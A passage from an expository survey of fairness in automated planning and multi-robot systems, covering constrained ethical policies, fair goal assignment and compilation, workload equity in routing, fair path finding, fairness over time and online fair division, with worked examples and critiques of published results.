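The deontological check is easy because it only requires looking at each action's moral value. Checking that a plan does no harm is hard, since the harm might disappear only if the agent skipped a particular combination of actions, and a plan with 20 actions has more than a million combinations. This problem is *co-NP-complete*. No known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case for such problems, and most researchers believe that none exists. The utilitarian and Asimovian checks may also require a search through plans that the agent never considered.

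Under the Asimovian principle, neither trolley problem has a permissible plan, because one person who could have lived dies if the agent acts, and five die if it does nothing. Assigning work can create the same problem. Suppose three employees must do eight jobs, and doing more than two counts as harmful overwork. Someone has to be overworked, but a different plan could have spared that person. Every plan that finishes the jobs is therefore impermissible.

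Apart from that kind of case, the principles have little to do with fair distribution. They add up moral values or check for harms, but none compares one person's share with another's. A plan in which one employee does all eight jobs can pass all six tests if nobody labels overwork as a harm. For the program to detect unfairness, a modeller first has to define it as a fact with a negative value.

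### Constraints on a policy

When outcomes are uncertain, the constraint has to apply to a policy instead of a fixed plan. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, keep the task and the moral requirement in separate modules. The system maximizes the value V of a policy π subject to a moral principle ρ, which every policy either satisfies or violates:

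maximize V(π) subject to ρ(π).

They give two reasons for not changing the reward function instead. Small changes to rewards can have large and unpredictable effects on behaviour, and a single reward function mixes the task with moral considerations that may have no common unit.

One of their principles works much like a fairness threshold. The modeller lists duties, sets a penalty for neglecting each one, and requires the expected total penalty to stay within a tolerance τ. If the duties were limits on each worker's load, the tolerance would cap the expected amount of overwork. But the total is a weighted sum, so one serious breach can count the same as several minor ones, and a policy could put all the overwork the tolerance allows on one worker. Protecting each worker would require a separate limit for each.

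Svegliato and colleagues tested this principle on a simulated self-driving car. They measured the *price of morality*, the loss in value compared with the best policy without the constraint. On one route, raising the tolerance from 3 to 9 reduced this loss from about 16% to 8%. With a tolerance of 9, the car chose at random between normal and high speed on the first road when there were few pedestrians.

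The random choice arises because the duty-based limit is linear in the expected number of times the car takes each action in each state. The whole problem is therefore a linear program, which is convex, so the planner can mix policies. In the warehouse, choosing the cheap plan with probability 4/7 and the even plan with probability 3/7 gives an expected gap of 5 and an expected cost of 12, which is less than the middle plan costs. The weight that matches this threshold is 1, but at that weight every mixture of the two plans scores 17, so only the threshold determines the probabilities.

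This may partly explain the results of their user study. Seven planning and robotics experts each built a policy for the same driving task by two methods, in random order. The car could commit certain speeding violations at most once in expectation and could never drive at high speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. When the experts stated this as a constraint, every policy met the requirement with exactly one expected violation, and the work took 24 minutes on average. When they adjusted the rewards, most policies either were too slow or broke the rules, and the work took 45 minutes. The study was small, and "at most once" is already a threshold, so the task suited the constraint method. A requirement such as "avoid violations unless the delay is serious" might have suited the reward method better.

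If no policy satisfies the moral principle, Svegliato and colleagues call the system *unrealizable* and advise the developer to reconsider it, changing the model or the moral requirements only if that is safe. Grandi and colleagues' planner would instead drop lower-ranked values automatically. Automatic relaxation suits the blood-delivery robot, which cannot wait for a person to decide while a patient is in surgery. A weekly work rota leaves time to consult someone, and a program that drops the fairness requirement every week without reporting it could hide a staff shortage.

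## Building fairness into a multi-agent planning problem

An ordinary planner takes goals, actions and costs as input, but has no separate input for fairness. Anyone who wants a fair plan must either divide the work among the agents before planning starts or express fairness through the goals, actions and costs. Pozanco and Borrajo built and tested a method of each kind.

### Four measures

Let gᵢ(π) be the number of goals that agent i achieves in plan π, where the first agent to make a goal true gets the credit for it. As before, c(πᵢ) is the cost of agent i's actions. Pozanco and Borrajo apply maximin and the smallest gap to both quantities:

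| | Goals achieved | Cost of actions (workload) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | maximize min gᵢ(π) | maximize min c(πᵢ) |
| Smallest gap | minimize max gᵢ(π) − min gᵢ(π) | minimize max c(πᵢ) − min c(πᵢ) |

The cheapest warehouse plan has the worst possible score on both goal measures. Its smallest workload is 0, and its workload gap is 9.

Every plan that finishes the eight jobs achieves the same eight goals, so one robot can gain a goal only if another loses one. The total workload isn't fixed, so workload maximin can score a plan higher because a robot drives in circles.

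### Assigning the goals first

The first method uses an integer program, an optimization problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if agent i gets goal j and 0 otherwise, and let eᵢⱼ be an estimate of what it would cost agent i to achieve goal j. In simplified form, the program for goal maximin is

maximize W·z − Σᵢⱼ eᵢⱼxᵢⱼ

subject to

- Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every goal j,
- Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≥ z for every agent i,
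- xᵢⱼ is 0 or 1.

The first constraint gives each goal to exactly one agent. The second keeps z from exceeding any agent's number of goals, so raising z means raising the smallest share. If the weight W is large enough, cost only decides between assignments with the same smallest share. With eight jobs and three robots, z can be at most 2, so the program picks the (3, 3, 2) or (4, 2, 2) assignment with the lowest estimated cost.

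The other measures need small changes. To minimize the gap between the largest and smallest shares, the modeller adds a variable y that is at least as large as every agent's share and minimizes y − z. To measure workloads, the modeller replaces each agent's number of goals with its estimated cost, Σⱼ eᵢⱼxᵢⱼ. Once the program has assigned the goals, a planner looks for a plan in which each agent achieves its own goals.

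In the warehouse, such a plan may not exist. The program can give each robot one of the three hammer jobs despite the shortage of hammers, because any robot could fetch a hammer if the others left one available. This can easily happen by chance, since 540 of the 1,680 ways to divide the jobs 3, 3 and 2 among the robots give every robot a hammer job.

A modeller who notices the problem can fix it by adding a variable hᵢ that is 1 if robot i does any hammer jobs, and requiring xᵢⱼ ≤ hᵢ for jobs 1, 2 and 3 and h₁ + h₂ + h₃ ≤ 2. But tasks can contain many such interactions, and people usually use a planner to avoid working them all out by hand.

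The workload estimates can also be wrong when jobs share a route, as the courier's orders did, so an assignment that balances the estimates may still divide the actual work unevenly.

### Compiling fairness into the task

The second method leaves the assignment to the planner. Pozanco and Borrajo rewrite the planning task so that it keeps track of who achieves each goal and charges for an uneven result. This kind of rewriting is called *compilation*. It makes three additions to the task:

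1. Each agent gets a counter, which starts at zero.
2. Each goal gets a "done" mark. When an agent makes an unmarked goal true, the goal receives its mark and the agent's counter goes up by one. The mark stays in place, so nobody can collect credit for the same goal twice.
3. The plan must end with one of several new final actions. Each one requires that all the original goals are true and that the counters show a particular distribution. Its cost depends on how unfair that distribution is.

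If it does not matter which robot gets which share, there are ten ways to distribute eight jobs among three robots:

| Distribution | Smallest share | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0, 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 7, 1, 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 6, 2, 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 5, 3, 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 4, 4, 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 6, 1, 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 5, 2, 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 4, 3, 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, 3, 2 | 2 | 1 |

For goal maximin, a modeller could charge 2P for the five distributions with a smallest share of 0, P for the next three and nothing for the last two. A simplified final action for the first row, with P set to 4, might look like this:

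```
(:action finish-8-0-0
  :parameters (?r1 ?r2 ?r3 - robot)
  :precondition (and (all-jobs-done)
    (different ?r1 ?r2 ?r3)
    (count ?r1 n8) (count ?r2 n0) (count ?r3 n0))
  :effect (and (finished)
    (increase (total-cost) 8)))
```

The charge works like the weights in the previous section. Suppose again that the cheap plan costs 9 and the even plan, with its (3, 3, 2) distribution, costs 16. When P is 4, the charge raises the cheap plan's total to 9 + 8 = 17, so the even plan is better. When P is 3, the total is 9 + 6 = 15, so the cheap plan is better. If P is larger than any possible saving in cost, fairness has priority.

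Because the planner chooses the actions and the distribution together, it cannot assign a third hammer job that nobody can do. For instance, it could have the blue and green robots share the hammer jobs and still reach a (3, 3, 2) distribution by giving the orange robot ordinary jobs.

Pozanco and Borrajo prove that the compilation is sound and complete. *Soundness* means that every plan for the rewritten task gives a valid plan for the original one. The additions never relax an action's original preconditions or alter its original effects, so removing the final action and the record-keeping leaves a valid plan. *Completeness* means that the rewriting loses no solutions. It holds because every plan for the original task ends with some distribution of the goals, and the list contains a final action for every distribution. These results do not guarantee that a planner will find the fairest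 plan. For that, it would have to solve the rewritten task optimally, with charges large enough to give fairness priority.

The compilation can handle goal counts because the number of goals is fixed, so the modeller can list every distribution in advance. The list can still be long, with 192 distributions for 20 goals and five agents. Workloads can't be listed this way because a robot can always make one more move. Even if the modeller capped each of the three robots at 12 units of energy and counted only whole units, there would be 455 distributions instead of ten.

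### Results on 180 problems

Pozanco and Borrajo tested the methods on 180 problems from nine planning domains. LAMA, an ordinary planner with no fairness requirement, solved 175. The method that assigns goals first solved 170 to 174, depending on the fairness measure, and the compilation solved 141 or 142.

The comparison of plan quality covers the 110 problems that every method solved. The best plan found for each problem scores 1 and the others score a fraction of that, so a plan that costs twice as much as the lowest-cost one gets 0.5 for cost. The maximum total is 110. On goal maximin, the compilation scored about 101 and LAMA 38, because LAMA often left some agents with nothing to do. On plan cost, the compilation scored about 90 and LAMA about 105, the totals they would get if their plans always cost 22% and 5% more, respectively, than the lowest-cost ones found.

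Pozanco and Borrajo conclude that making plans fair does not raise their cost much. That is a reasonable reading of the scores for these 110 problems, but the comparison leaves out the problems the compilation could not solve. The compilation solved over 30 fewer problems than LAMA, and a company that has to ship its orders today may care more about getting a plan at all than about using 20% more fuel. Assigning the goals first avoided most of those failures. A practical system could try the compilation first and fall back on assigning the goals if the compilation runs out of time.

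### Useless work that looks fair

The tests also showed the weakness of workload maximin. Madagascar, a planner that translates planning tasks into logical formulas, scored best on this measure, which Pozanco and Borrajo attribute to unnecessary actions in its plans.

Minimizing the gap has the same problem. *Workload Equity in Vehicle Routing Problems* (Matl, Hartl and Vidal, 2016) examines this objective for vehicles that serve customers from a depot. In one example, five vehicles can cover all the customers with routes between 72.21 and 75.48 units long. Another solution has routes between 81.28 and 81.90. It reduces the gap between the longest and shortest routes from 3.27 to 0.62, but every driver travels farther and the total distance rises by 10%. According to Matl and colleagues, an extreme version has appeared in research on siting public facilities, where minimizing inequality can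 place the facilities as far from everyone as possible.

To find out how common such solutions are, Matl and colleagues solved 60 small problems, each with 14 customers and two to five vehicles. They listed every solution that offered the best available trade-off between total distance and a measure of inequality. When the measure was the gap, each problem had about 30 such solutions, and only 14% of them were *consistent*. For each of the rest, another solution reduced the total distance without lengthening any vehicle's route, but had a larger gap. With the standard deviation and the Gini index, only 11% and 12% of solutions were consistent.

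Even if detours are banned, a planner can create extra work by giving jobs to the wrong agents. Suppose that one job takes the blue robot 1 unit of work and the green robot 4, while another takes the blue robot 4 and the green robot 1. Workload maximin gives each robot the job that is harder for it, since the smallest workload is then 4 instead of 1. Neither robot takes a detour. The integer program can also produce this assignment if W is above 2. Matl and colleagues found the same problem in vehicle routing, where some inconsistent solutions used the shortest possible route for every vehicle's set of customers. They also warn against requiring a minimum workload for each vehicle, because this can lead to inconsistent solutions whatever the measure of inequality.

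Minimizing the largest load avoids useless work as long as minimizing total cost is the second aim. Matl and colleagues prove this. If one plan gives some agents less work than another and gives nobody more, its largest load cannot be higher and its total cost is lower, so the plan with the extra work cannot be a best trade-off between the two aims. All the solutions they found with this measure were consistent. Without the second aim, the measure would still allow levelling down.

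This measure protects the busiest agent but does not ensure that everyone takes part. The fastest warehouse plan, which also minimizes the largest load if the robots never wait, leaves the orange robot idle. The measure can also rank plans badly. Matl and colleagues point out that it ranks loads of (19, 19, 11, 1) above (20, 10, 10, 10). Leximin for burdens ranks them the same way.

Another option is to minimize a *p-norm* of the loads,

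(x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ)^(1/p).

As *Equitable Routing* (2024) explains, the p-norm of the loads is the total load when p = 1, and it approaches the largest load as p grows. Take loads of (9, 0, 0) and (4, 4, 4), where a lower score is better. With p = 1, the first division scores 9 and the second 12, so the first is better. With p = 2, the second is better, with a score of about 6.9 against 9. Adding work to any load increases the p-norm for every finite p, so useless work never improves the score. The p-norm may also be easier to minimize than the largest load. The usual exact methods perform poorly when they minimize the longest route, because the simplified problems they solve along the way give weak lower bounds on its length. However, the modeller has to choose p, which is as hard to justify as a weight.

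Workloads can often be balanced better without adding useless work. In the problems studied by Matl and colleagues, switching from the lowest-cost solution to the next-lowest-cost consistent one, in which every vehicle takes its shortest route, reduced the workload gap by about 40% on average and raised the cost by about 2%. *A segment anchoring-based balancing algorithm for agricultural multi-robot task allocation* (2025) describes a practical way to redistribute existing tasks among farm robots. The robots have to return to charge, so the algorithm leaves each robot's schedule unchanged up to its last charging stop. It pools the tasks after those stops, plans new rounds for them and assigns the rounds to even out working times.

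### Sharing out delays in path finding

In *multi-agent path finding*, each robot already has its own destination, so the planner distributes delays instead of jobs. The robots move across a map in time steps. Two robots may not be in the same place at once or swap places along an edge.

A standard method is *conflict-based search*, or CBS:

1. Find the shortest path for each robot as if it were alone.
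2. Find the first collision. Create two branches, each of which forbids one of the two robots from being in that place at that time, and find that robot a new shortest path.
3. Continue from the branch with the lowest total cost until its paths contain no collisions.

When robots' planned paths collide, ordinary conflict-based search (CBS) chooses which robot gives way based on total cost, so the same robot may have to give way repeatedly.

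Anand, Ali and Banerjee (2026), in *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem*, add fairness to this search. Robot i receives a value uᵢ for reaching its destination and pays a cost for each time step, including steps spent waiting. Its welfare Wᵢ is the value minus the total cost. They use three conditions:

- *ε-envy-freeness* requires |Wᵢ − Wⱼ| ≤ ε for every pair of robots.
- *Max-min fairness* is maximin applied to welfare.
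- *Proportional fairness* requires that no other plan has a positive sum of percentage changes in welfare.

Despite its name, the first condition is a limit on the gap in welfare, not envy-freeness in the usual sense.

The Fair-CBS algorithm continues searching after it finds a collision-free plan. It keeps every such plan that meets the limit on the gap, then applies the other two conditions to those plans and returns the one with the highest total welfare. Because it applies the limit first, the algorithm can discard a plan with welfares of 9 and 5 and keep one with 4 and 4, even though both robots have higher welfare in the first.

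Anand and colleagues state that Fair-CBS finds a fair plan whenever one exists, but the published algorithm does not. Suppose that two robots each have a welfare of 10 minus the number of steps they take, and that ε, the largest allowed gap between their welfares, is 1.5. Their shortest paths take 2 and 6 steps and never cross, so their welfares are 8 and 4, and the gap is too large. Fair-CBS discards this plan and has nothing left to search, because it creates new branches only when there is a collision. A fair plan does exist, since the first robot could wait for three steps and reduce its welfare to 5. Their proof relies on the search generating every possible plan, but CBS only generates shortest paths that respect the restrictions added so far.

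Their second algorithm, Fair-ICTS, would find that plan. It gradually increases the number of steps each robot takes and tests every combination. Here it would make the first robot wait only to make it worse off, which is another case of levelling down. As written, the algorithm can also run forever, although Anand and colleagues state that it always stops if a plan without collisions exists. If the two robots' values were 10 and 10.5 and each step cost 1, their welfares would always differ by at least 0.5, so with ε at 0.2 the algorithm would never stop lengthening the paths.

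The experiments tested both algorithms on four standard maps, with 100 random sets of starting points and destinations for each setting. Fair-ICTS took at most about 3 seconds on average. Fair-CBS took up to about 35 seconds on an empty 16 × 16 map, and between 7 and 92 seconds on the largest map, despite a stated limit of 60 seconds. Both solved fewer problems as the number of robots increased. The experiments do not show how much total welfare the robots lost to the fairness conditions.

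The choice of welfare measure also makes those results hard to interpret. Anand and colleagues drew each robot's value at random between 0.001 and 1. Two robots with values of 0.9 and 0.1 could therefore have very different welfares even on an empty map where neither delayed the other. Limiting that gap penalizes the higher-value robot for having a valuable destination.

*Counterfactual Fairness Filter for Fair-Delay Multi-Robot Navigation* (Asano, Yonetani and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by comparing delays. A robot's delay is its actual travel time minus the time it would have needed if the other robots had stood still. Only the time lost to other robots counts, so a long journey is not a disadvantage in itself. The paper measures unfairness as the variance of these delays.

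In Asano and colleagues' system, each robot keeps a running estimate, called its *patience*, of how much it has lost by cooperating. Nearby robots exchange these estimates. A learned filter then decides which robots may move, and a separate module steers them. The system had a higher success rate, shorter travel times and fairer delays than earlier learning methods designed for fairness. Minimizing the variance of delays alone would encourage useless waiting, since delays of (6, 6, 6) have a variance of 0 and delays of (0, 0, 6) have a variance of 8. Asano and colleagues therefore also reward efficiency during training and measure travel time separately.

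Anand and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had considered fairness in path finding. But besides the work on delays, Matsui's *Investigation of MAPF Problem Considering Fairness and Worst Case*, presented at a 2025 conference, had already combined Conflict-Based Search (CBS) with leximin, applied to the costs of the robots' paths. Matsui warns that the number of branches may explode sooner than when the search considers only the longest path. If protecting the slowest robot is enough, Maliah, Atzmon and Felner (2025), in *Minimizing Makespan with Conflict-Based Search for Optimal Multi-Agent Path Finding*, offer a version of CBS that minimizes the latest arrival time and can significantly outperform earlier algorithms for that task.

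Matsui also applies the idea to the places that robots pass through, whose residents may have to put up with noise or traffic. In one small example, the route with the lowest total cost, 5, includes a step that costs 2. A longer route costs 6, but each of its steps costs only 1. Comparing the worst steps first favours the longer route. It would also favour a route with a thousand steps of cost 1, because no number of these steps outweighs one step of cost 2. Minimizing the worst burden therefore no longer prevents useless motion when each step counts as a separate burden. Matsui notes that a search using this comparison may have no natural limit on the length of the paths it explores.

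When the robots belong to different owners, the planner also depends on what the owners report. *Scalable Mechanism Design for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2024) uses payments to make honest reporting the best strategy while maximizing total welfare. Anand and colleagues object that this can leave large gaps in welfare, and propose payments for their fair plans. But their fairness test also depends on the reported costs. In the example with paths of 2 and 6 steps, the owner of the first robot could report a cost of 3 per step instead of 1. The robot's welfare would appear to be 4, the gap would disappear, and Fair-ICTS would no longer make it wait. The payments are defined for a given set of fair plans, so showing that honesty is the best strategy would also require an argument about reports that change the set.

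### Dividing tasks among robots

When the tasks have not yet been assigned, researchers in robotics usually measure balance by when the last robot finishes. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026) evaluates teams by the total number of steps they take and by the largest number that any one robot takes. Its robots divide the tasks among themselves, and the experiments vary how many future tasks a robot may claim at once, from one to 12. A limit on claims stops one robot from reserving every task at the start, but a fast robot can still do most of the work by claiming new tasks as it finishes old ones.

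Finishing early and sharing the work evenly often go together. *Crop Spirals* (2025) tested three identical robots in a simulated field laid out as a square spiral, with batches of five to 21 destinations. A simple greedy rule finished the batches 33 to 37% sooner than the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the assignment with the lowest total cost. It also balanced the workloads slightly better, although neither method was designed for fairness. When the robots are identical, overloading one delays the whole batch, so an operator who wants to finish early has a reason to balance the work even without a concern for fairness. That reason is weaker if one robot is much faster than the others, since finishing early may then require giving it most of the work.

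Work becomes harder to balance as teams grow. *Priority-Aware Multi-Robot Coverage Path Planning* (2026) plans routes for robots that must cover a whole area, such as a field or a floor, and measures balance by dividing the longest path by the average path. The ratio was 1.01 for five robots and 1.27 for 20, so the busiest robot in the larger team travelled 27% farther than average. An existing method had a ratio of 1.21 for 20 robots, but results varied so much between trials that the difference may be due to chance.

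Minimizing the largest cost is easy when each robot does one task and the costs are known. A program can pick a limit, check whether it can match every task to a robot within that limit, and lower the limit until no match exists. *Very Large-scale Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Challenging Environments via Robot Redistribution* (2025) deals with robots that get in one another's way, so the time a task takes depends on the other robots' routes. A robot that has reached its destination in a narrow aisle may block the robots behind it. The method moves robots during execution to keep routes clear, and measures actual task times instead of relying on estimates.

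A fair assignment can also become outdated while the robots are moving. *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares random, minimum-total-distance and min-max assignments of destinations. A min-max assignment minimizes the longest distance that any agent has to travel. If the assignment is fixed at the start, agents cannot exchange destinations when a better option appears on the way. Pozanco and Borrajo's first method has the same limitation, as does any plan made by their second, unless the company replans whenever conditions change.

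*DISPATCH* (2025) applies fairness to the tasks instead of the robots. Robots with different skills must reach and serve tasks spread across a space with obstacles, keeping travel and completion times low without neglecting any task. One of the paper's two notions of fairness adapts the Eisenberg–Gale method from economics, which maximizes a weighted sum of the logarithms of utilities. This is equivalent to maximizing Nash welfare when the weights are equal. The adapted version includes a travel penalty in the utilities, which could help the customer at location 8 in the warehouse.

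For teams that include people, Chang and colleagues replaced the measure that had failed in their bakery study with one based on equity, an idea they took from sociology and research on fair machine learning. Their new algorithm uses both this measure and efficiency, and it appeared able to balance the two in simulations and in a second study, which had seven participants. That sample is too small to show that the new measure matches what most workers would consider fair.

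## Fairness over time and by lottery

Two plans that give everyone the same total can still treat people very differently along the way. Alamdari and colleagues compare two schedules for delivering 80,000 doses of vaccine to countries A and B over four months. Under the first, A gets 20,000 doses in each of the first two months and B gets 20,000 in each of the last two. Under the second, each country gets 10,000 doses every month. Both schedules give each country 40,000 doses, but the first leaves B without any vaccine for two months. COVAX, the international programme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, explicitly aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm took past deliveries into account.

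### When to judge fairness

Alamdari and colleagues define a *fairness scheme* by three functions:

- The *status function* takes the history so far and gives each stakeholder a number, such as the doses received.
- The *filter* picks out the moments at which to judge fairness.
- The *aggregation function* turns the stakeholders' numbers at those moments into one score.

*Long-term fairness* depends only on the numbers at the end. *Periodic fairness* depends on the numbers at regular intervals, such as every month, and *anytime fairness* depends on the numbers after every step. *Bounded fairness* depends on the numbers whenever a certain condition is met, such as when another million doses have been delivered.

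Suppose the score is the average gap between the two countries' totals at the moments being counted. The table adds two schedules in which the countries take turns. All figures are in thousands of doses.

| Who gets each month's doses | A's lead after each month | Average gap | Sum of A's leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 20, 40, 20, 0 | 20 | 80 |
| A, B, A, B | 20, 0, 20, 0 | 10 | 40 |
| A, B, B, A | 20, 0, −20, 0 | 10 | 0 |
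| Half each, every month | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four schedules have perfect long-term fairness. A check every two months would reveal the first schedule's gap of 40,000 doses at the halfway point, but it would give taking turns the same score as equal monthly shipments.

The average gap is the same for A, B, A, B and A, B, B, A, although in the first A is ahead twice and B never is. Alamdari and colleagues distinguish the two by subtracting the average status from each stakeholder's status at each moment and adding up the results over time, so a period behind can make up for a period ahead. By this measure, A, B, B, A is perfectly fair. Whether the two periods cancel out in practice depends on the good, since a later month in the lead does not help people in B who fell ill while A was ahead.

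### Memory

At the start of the third month, the lorries and the remaining doses may be in the same places whether A has received everything so far or each country has received half. The fairest next shipment differs between the two cases. Fairness here is *non-Markovian*, meaning that it depends on the history as well as the present state. An ordinary policy uses only the present state, so it treats the two cases the same.

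The remedy is to add a memory to the state. A *memory augmentation* consists of a finite set of memory states, an initial one, and a rule that updates the memory after each action. Pozanco and Borrajo's counters, which record how many goals each robot has achieved, are such a memory in ordinary planning. Once the memory holds everything the status function needs, a program can compute the fairness score at each step from the enlarged state. If the overall score is a sum of those scores, possibly discounted, the program can treat each one as a reward and use standard methods. Checking fairness every 12 steps also requires a counter in the memory that cycles from 0 to 11. Schemes that combine the scores in other ways, for instance by taking the worst one, may need more memory.

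Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough to determine everyone's status exactly when the status function is *value-regular*. This means that the function takes only finitely many values and that, for each value, a machine with a fixed number of internal states can read any history step by step and determine whether it produces that value. If the function is value-regular, the memory can run all of these machines side by side. Conversely, if some finite memory is enough, that memory and the original state together form such a machine.

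Counting doughnuts fails the first condition because the counts have no upper limit if a shop can go on handing them out forever. Tracking only whether two children have had equal numbers also fails, even though there are just two possible answers. Suppose the memory has 100 states. The first child's lead can take any of the 101 values from 0 to 100, so at least two leads must share a memory state. Say they are 3 and 50. If the second child now gets three doughnuts in a row, the counts are equal in the first case and 47 apart in the second, but the memory state is the same in both.

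A fixed horizon removes the problem because a finite memory can then list every possible combination of counts. With 24 doughnuts and three children, there are 2,925 combinations of how many doughnuts each child has received so far. A fair policy may also need much less memory than a fairness measure. Three children can take turns forever if the server remembers only whose turn is next. The theorem concerns judging any possible history, including very unequal ones that a good policy would never produce.

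### Learning a fair policy

Learning can be slow even with a finite memory. A program that has learned what to do when the counts are (4, 4, 3) must still learn what to do at (5, 5, 4), although the same choice is right in both cases. Alamdari and colleagues' algorithm, FairQCM, addresses this by learning more from each step. It builds on Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of every action in every state from observed steps. After each real step, FairQCM also calculates what the memory and reward would have been if the counts had been different, and learns from those hypothetical steps too. This is valid because the counts do not affect who turns up at the counter. The program must choose the alternative counts before it observes the result of the action. If it added hypothetical steps only after winning a lottery, for example, it would overestimate the chance of winning.

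Alamdari and colleagues tested a neural-network version of FairQCM in a simulated doughnut shop. The shop bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps. Each of five customers is at the counter with probability 0.8, and a doughnut given to an absent customer goes to waste. The reward at each step is the sum of log(doughnuts received + 1) over the customers, a form of Nash welfare. Over ten runs of 1,000 episodes each, FairQCM reached higher accumulated welfare than programs that stored the same counts without the imagined steps. It also beat a recurrent network that had to form its own memory, though that network learned to avoid waste sooner. The researchers show these results as learning curves and don't give numbers for the size of the advantage.

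The second test simulated a bank with four loan applicants over 40 steps. Two applicants start with a 50% chance of repaying and two with a 90% chance. The bank must make at least a 10% profit while keeping the number of loans to the two groups as equal as possible at every step. All the methods met the profit target, and FairQCM again had the best fairness score. But the score counts every loan as a benefit. In the simulation, a default lowers the borrower's credit score, so an extra loan to someone with a 50% chance of repaying can easily do harm. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) also measures fairness over time, in simulated hiring and fraud detection, and finds that fairness between groups does not necessarily imply fairness between individuals, or vice versa. For example, two groups can receive equal numbers of loans even if one person in each group gets all of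 them.

### Discounting the past

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, object that exact totals become unmanageable in long tasks. They propose to let old benefits fade. If uₜ is what an agent receives at step t, its remembered total is

Zₜ = γZₜ₋₁ + uₜ,

where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0, only the present step counts, and with γ = 1, the memory is an exact total. For any γ below 1, the remembered total can never exceed u_max/(1 − γ), where u_max is the most that an agent can receive in one step.

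| γ | Steps until a benefit counts half | Number of recent steps with the same total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 |

Suppose an agent can receive up to 1 unit per step and the program rounds totals to intervals of 0.1. After 10,000 steps, undiscounted totals need 100,000 intervals per agent. Discounted totals with γ = 0.99 need only 1,000, however long the task lasts. For ten agents, discounting reduces the number of combinations from 10⁵⁰ to 10³⁰. That is still too many for any program to list, so the main benefit is that the memory stops growing.

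Kumar and Yeoh tested the idea with ten agents and two items per step, where two of the agents consistently valued the items more than most of the others. They trained each program for a million steps. The program that kept exact totals did well in tasks of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than a program with no memory. Programs that discounted the past still learned to keep inequality low. The comparison somewhat disadvantages exact memory, because that program received raw totals, which grow even when everyone is treated equally. One of Alamdari and colleagues' programs stored only how far each customer was ahead of the worst-off one, a number that stays small as long as the policy is fair.

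One objection to discounting is that it erases old wrongs. With γ = 0.9, a benefit from 100 steps ago has a weight of less than 0.00003, so someone who went without it gets practically no compensation. Discounting can even reverse the compensation. In the schedule where A gets the first two vaccine shipments and B the last two, the same γ gives A a remembered total of about 30,800 doses after four months and B 38,000, although each has received 40,000. A planner that helps the country with the smaller remembered total would send the fifth shipment to A, even though B was the one that had to wait.

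Kumar and Yeoh defend discounting by citing research that shows people become more forgiving of wrongs over time. The research describes how people react, but a country that waited two months for vaccine may still have a claim to priority. Kumar and Yeoh also say that exact memory is especially relevant in long-term healthcare and education funding, where correcting historical disparities is crucial.

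The argument for discounting past allocations is stronger when agents join late. Suppose Alice is alone for ten steps and receives everything, and then Bob joins. A planner that equalizes undiscounted totals may give Bob everything until he catches up, although Alice took nothing from him. Discounting shortens this period, but it would also shorten Bob's compensation if he had been there all along and the planner had ignored him. A status function that counts only what Alice and Bob received while both were present would distinguish the two cases.

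### When goods arrive one at a time

The methods so far assume that the planner knows, or can learn, what is likely to come next. A food bank often doesn't know what tomorrow's donations will be, and has to hand out today's before they spoil. In *online fair division*, goods arrive one by one, and the planner must assign each one immediately and permanently. The envy-cycle procedure also hands out goods one at a time, but it depends on swapping bundles later, and a food bank can't take back food it has already given out.

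This makes even very weak guarantees impossible. An agent's *proportional share* is the value it places on all the goods divided by the number of agents. An allocation is *proportional up to one good* (PROP1) if every agent would reach its proportional share after adding one good it did not get. PROP1 is weaker than EF1. Neoh and Teh (2026) prove in *Closing Gaps in Online Fair Division* that no online method can guarantee any fixed fraction of PROP1 against an opponent who chooses each good after seeing where the earlier ones went. This remains true if agents may add two goods, or any other fixed number, or if the planner knows how many goods will arrive.

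The opponent brings two agents close to the limit at the same moment. Suppose Ann has nothing she values and has missed two goods worth 10 each to her. Her proportional share is 10, and adding one missed good brings her exactly to 10. Ben is in the same position with two other goods. If a good then arrives that both value at 10, whoever misses it has a proportional share of 15, but adding one missed good still brings that agent only to 10. Neoh and Teh show that the opponent can force a similar position whatever rule the planner uses.

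Even a little information about the future can change this. If the planner knows in advance the highest value each agent will place on any single good, Neoh and Teh's algorithm guarantees every agent at least 19/30, or about 63%, of what PROP1 requires. The previous guarantee for n agents was 1/n, or 10% for ten agents.

Limited capacity makes the problem harder, because accepting one good may leave no room for a better one. In *Online Fair Division with Budget Constraints*, Cohen, Teh and colleagues (2026) study feasible envy-freeness, which compares an agent's bundle only with the parts of other bundles, or of the unassigned goods, that would fit within that agent's capacity. They prove that no deterministic online method can guarantee any fixed approximation to this condition, even if each comparison ignores some fixed number of goods. The result holds even for two agents with equal capacities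 who agree on the value of every good, when all goods are the same size and the planner knows how many will arrive.

For example, two couriers have vans that hold two parcels each, and each courier's load must be worth at least 10% of any other load that would fit, after removing one parcel from that other load.

1. Four parcels worth 1 each arrive. If a courier takes none, at least two stay unassigned, and removing one still leaves a parcel worth 1 against an empty van. Each courier must therefore take at least one.
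2. Four parcels worth 100 each arrive. By the same reasoning, each courier must take one of these, and both vans are now full.
3. Four parcels worth 10,000 each arrive, and none of them fits. Each courier has a load worth 101 and could have had one worth far more than ten times as much.

If the planner leaves a courier without a parcel in either of the first two rounds, the opponent sends only worthless parcels from then on. Larger vans only increase the number of rounds the opponent needs.

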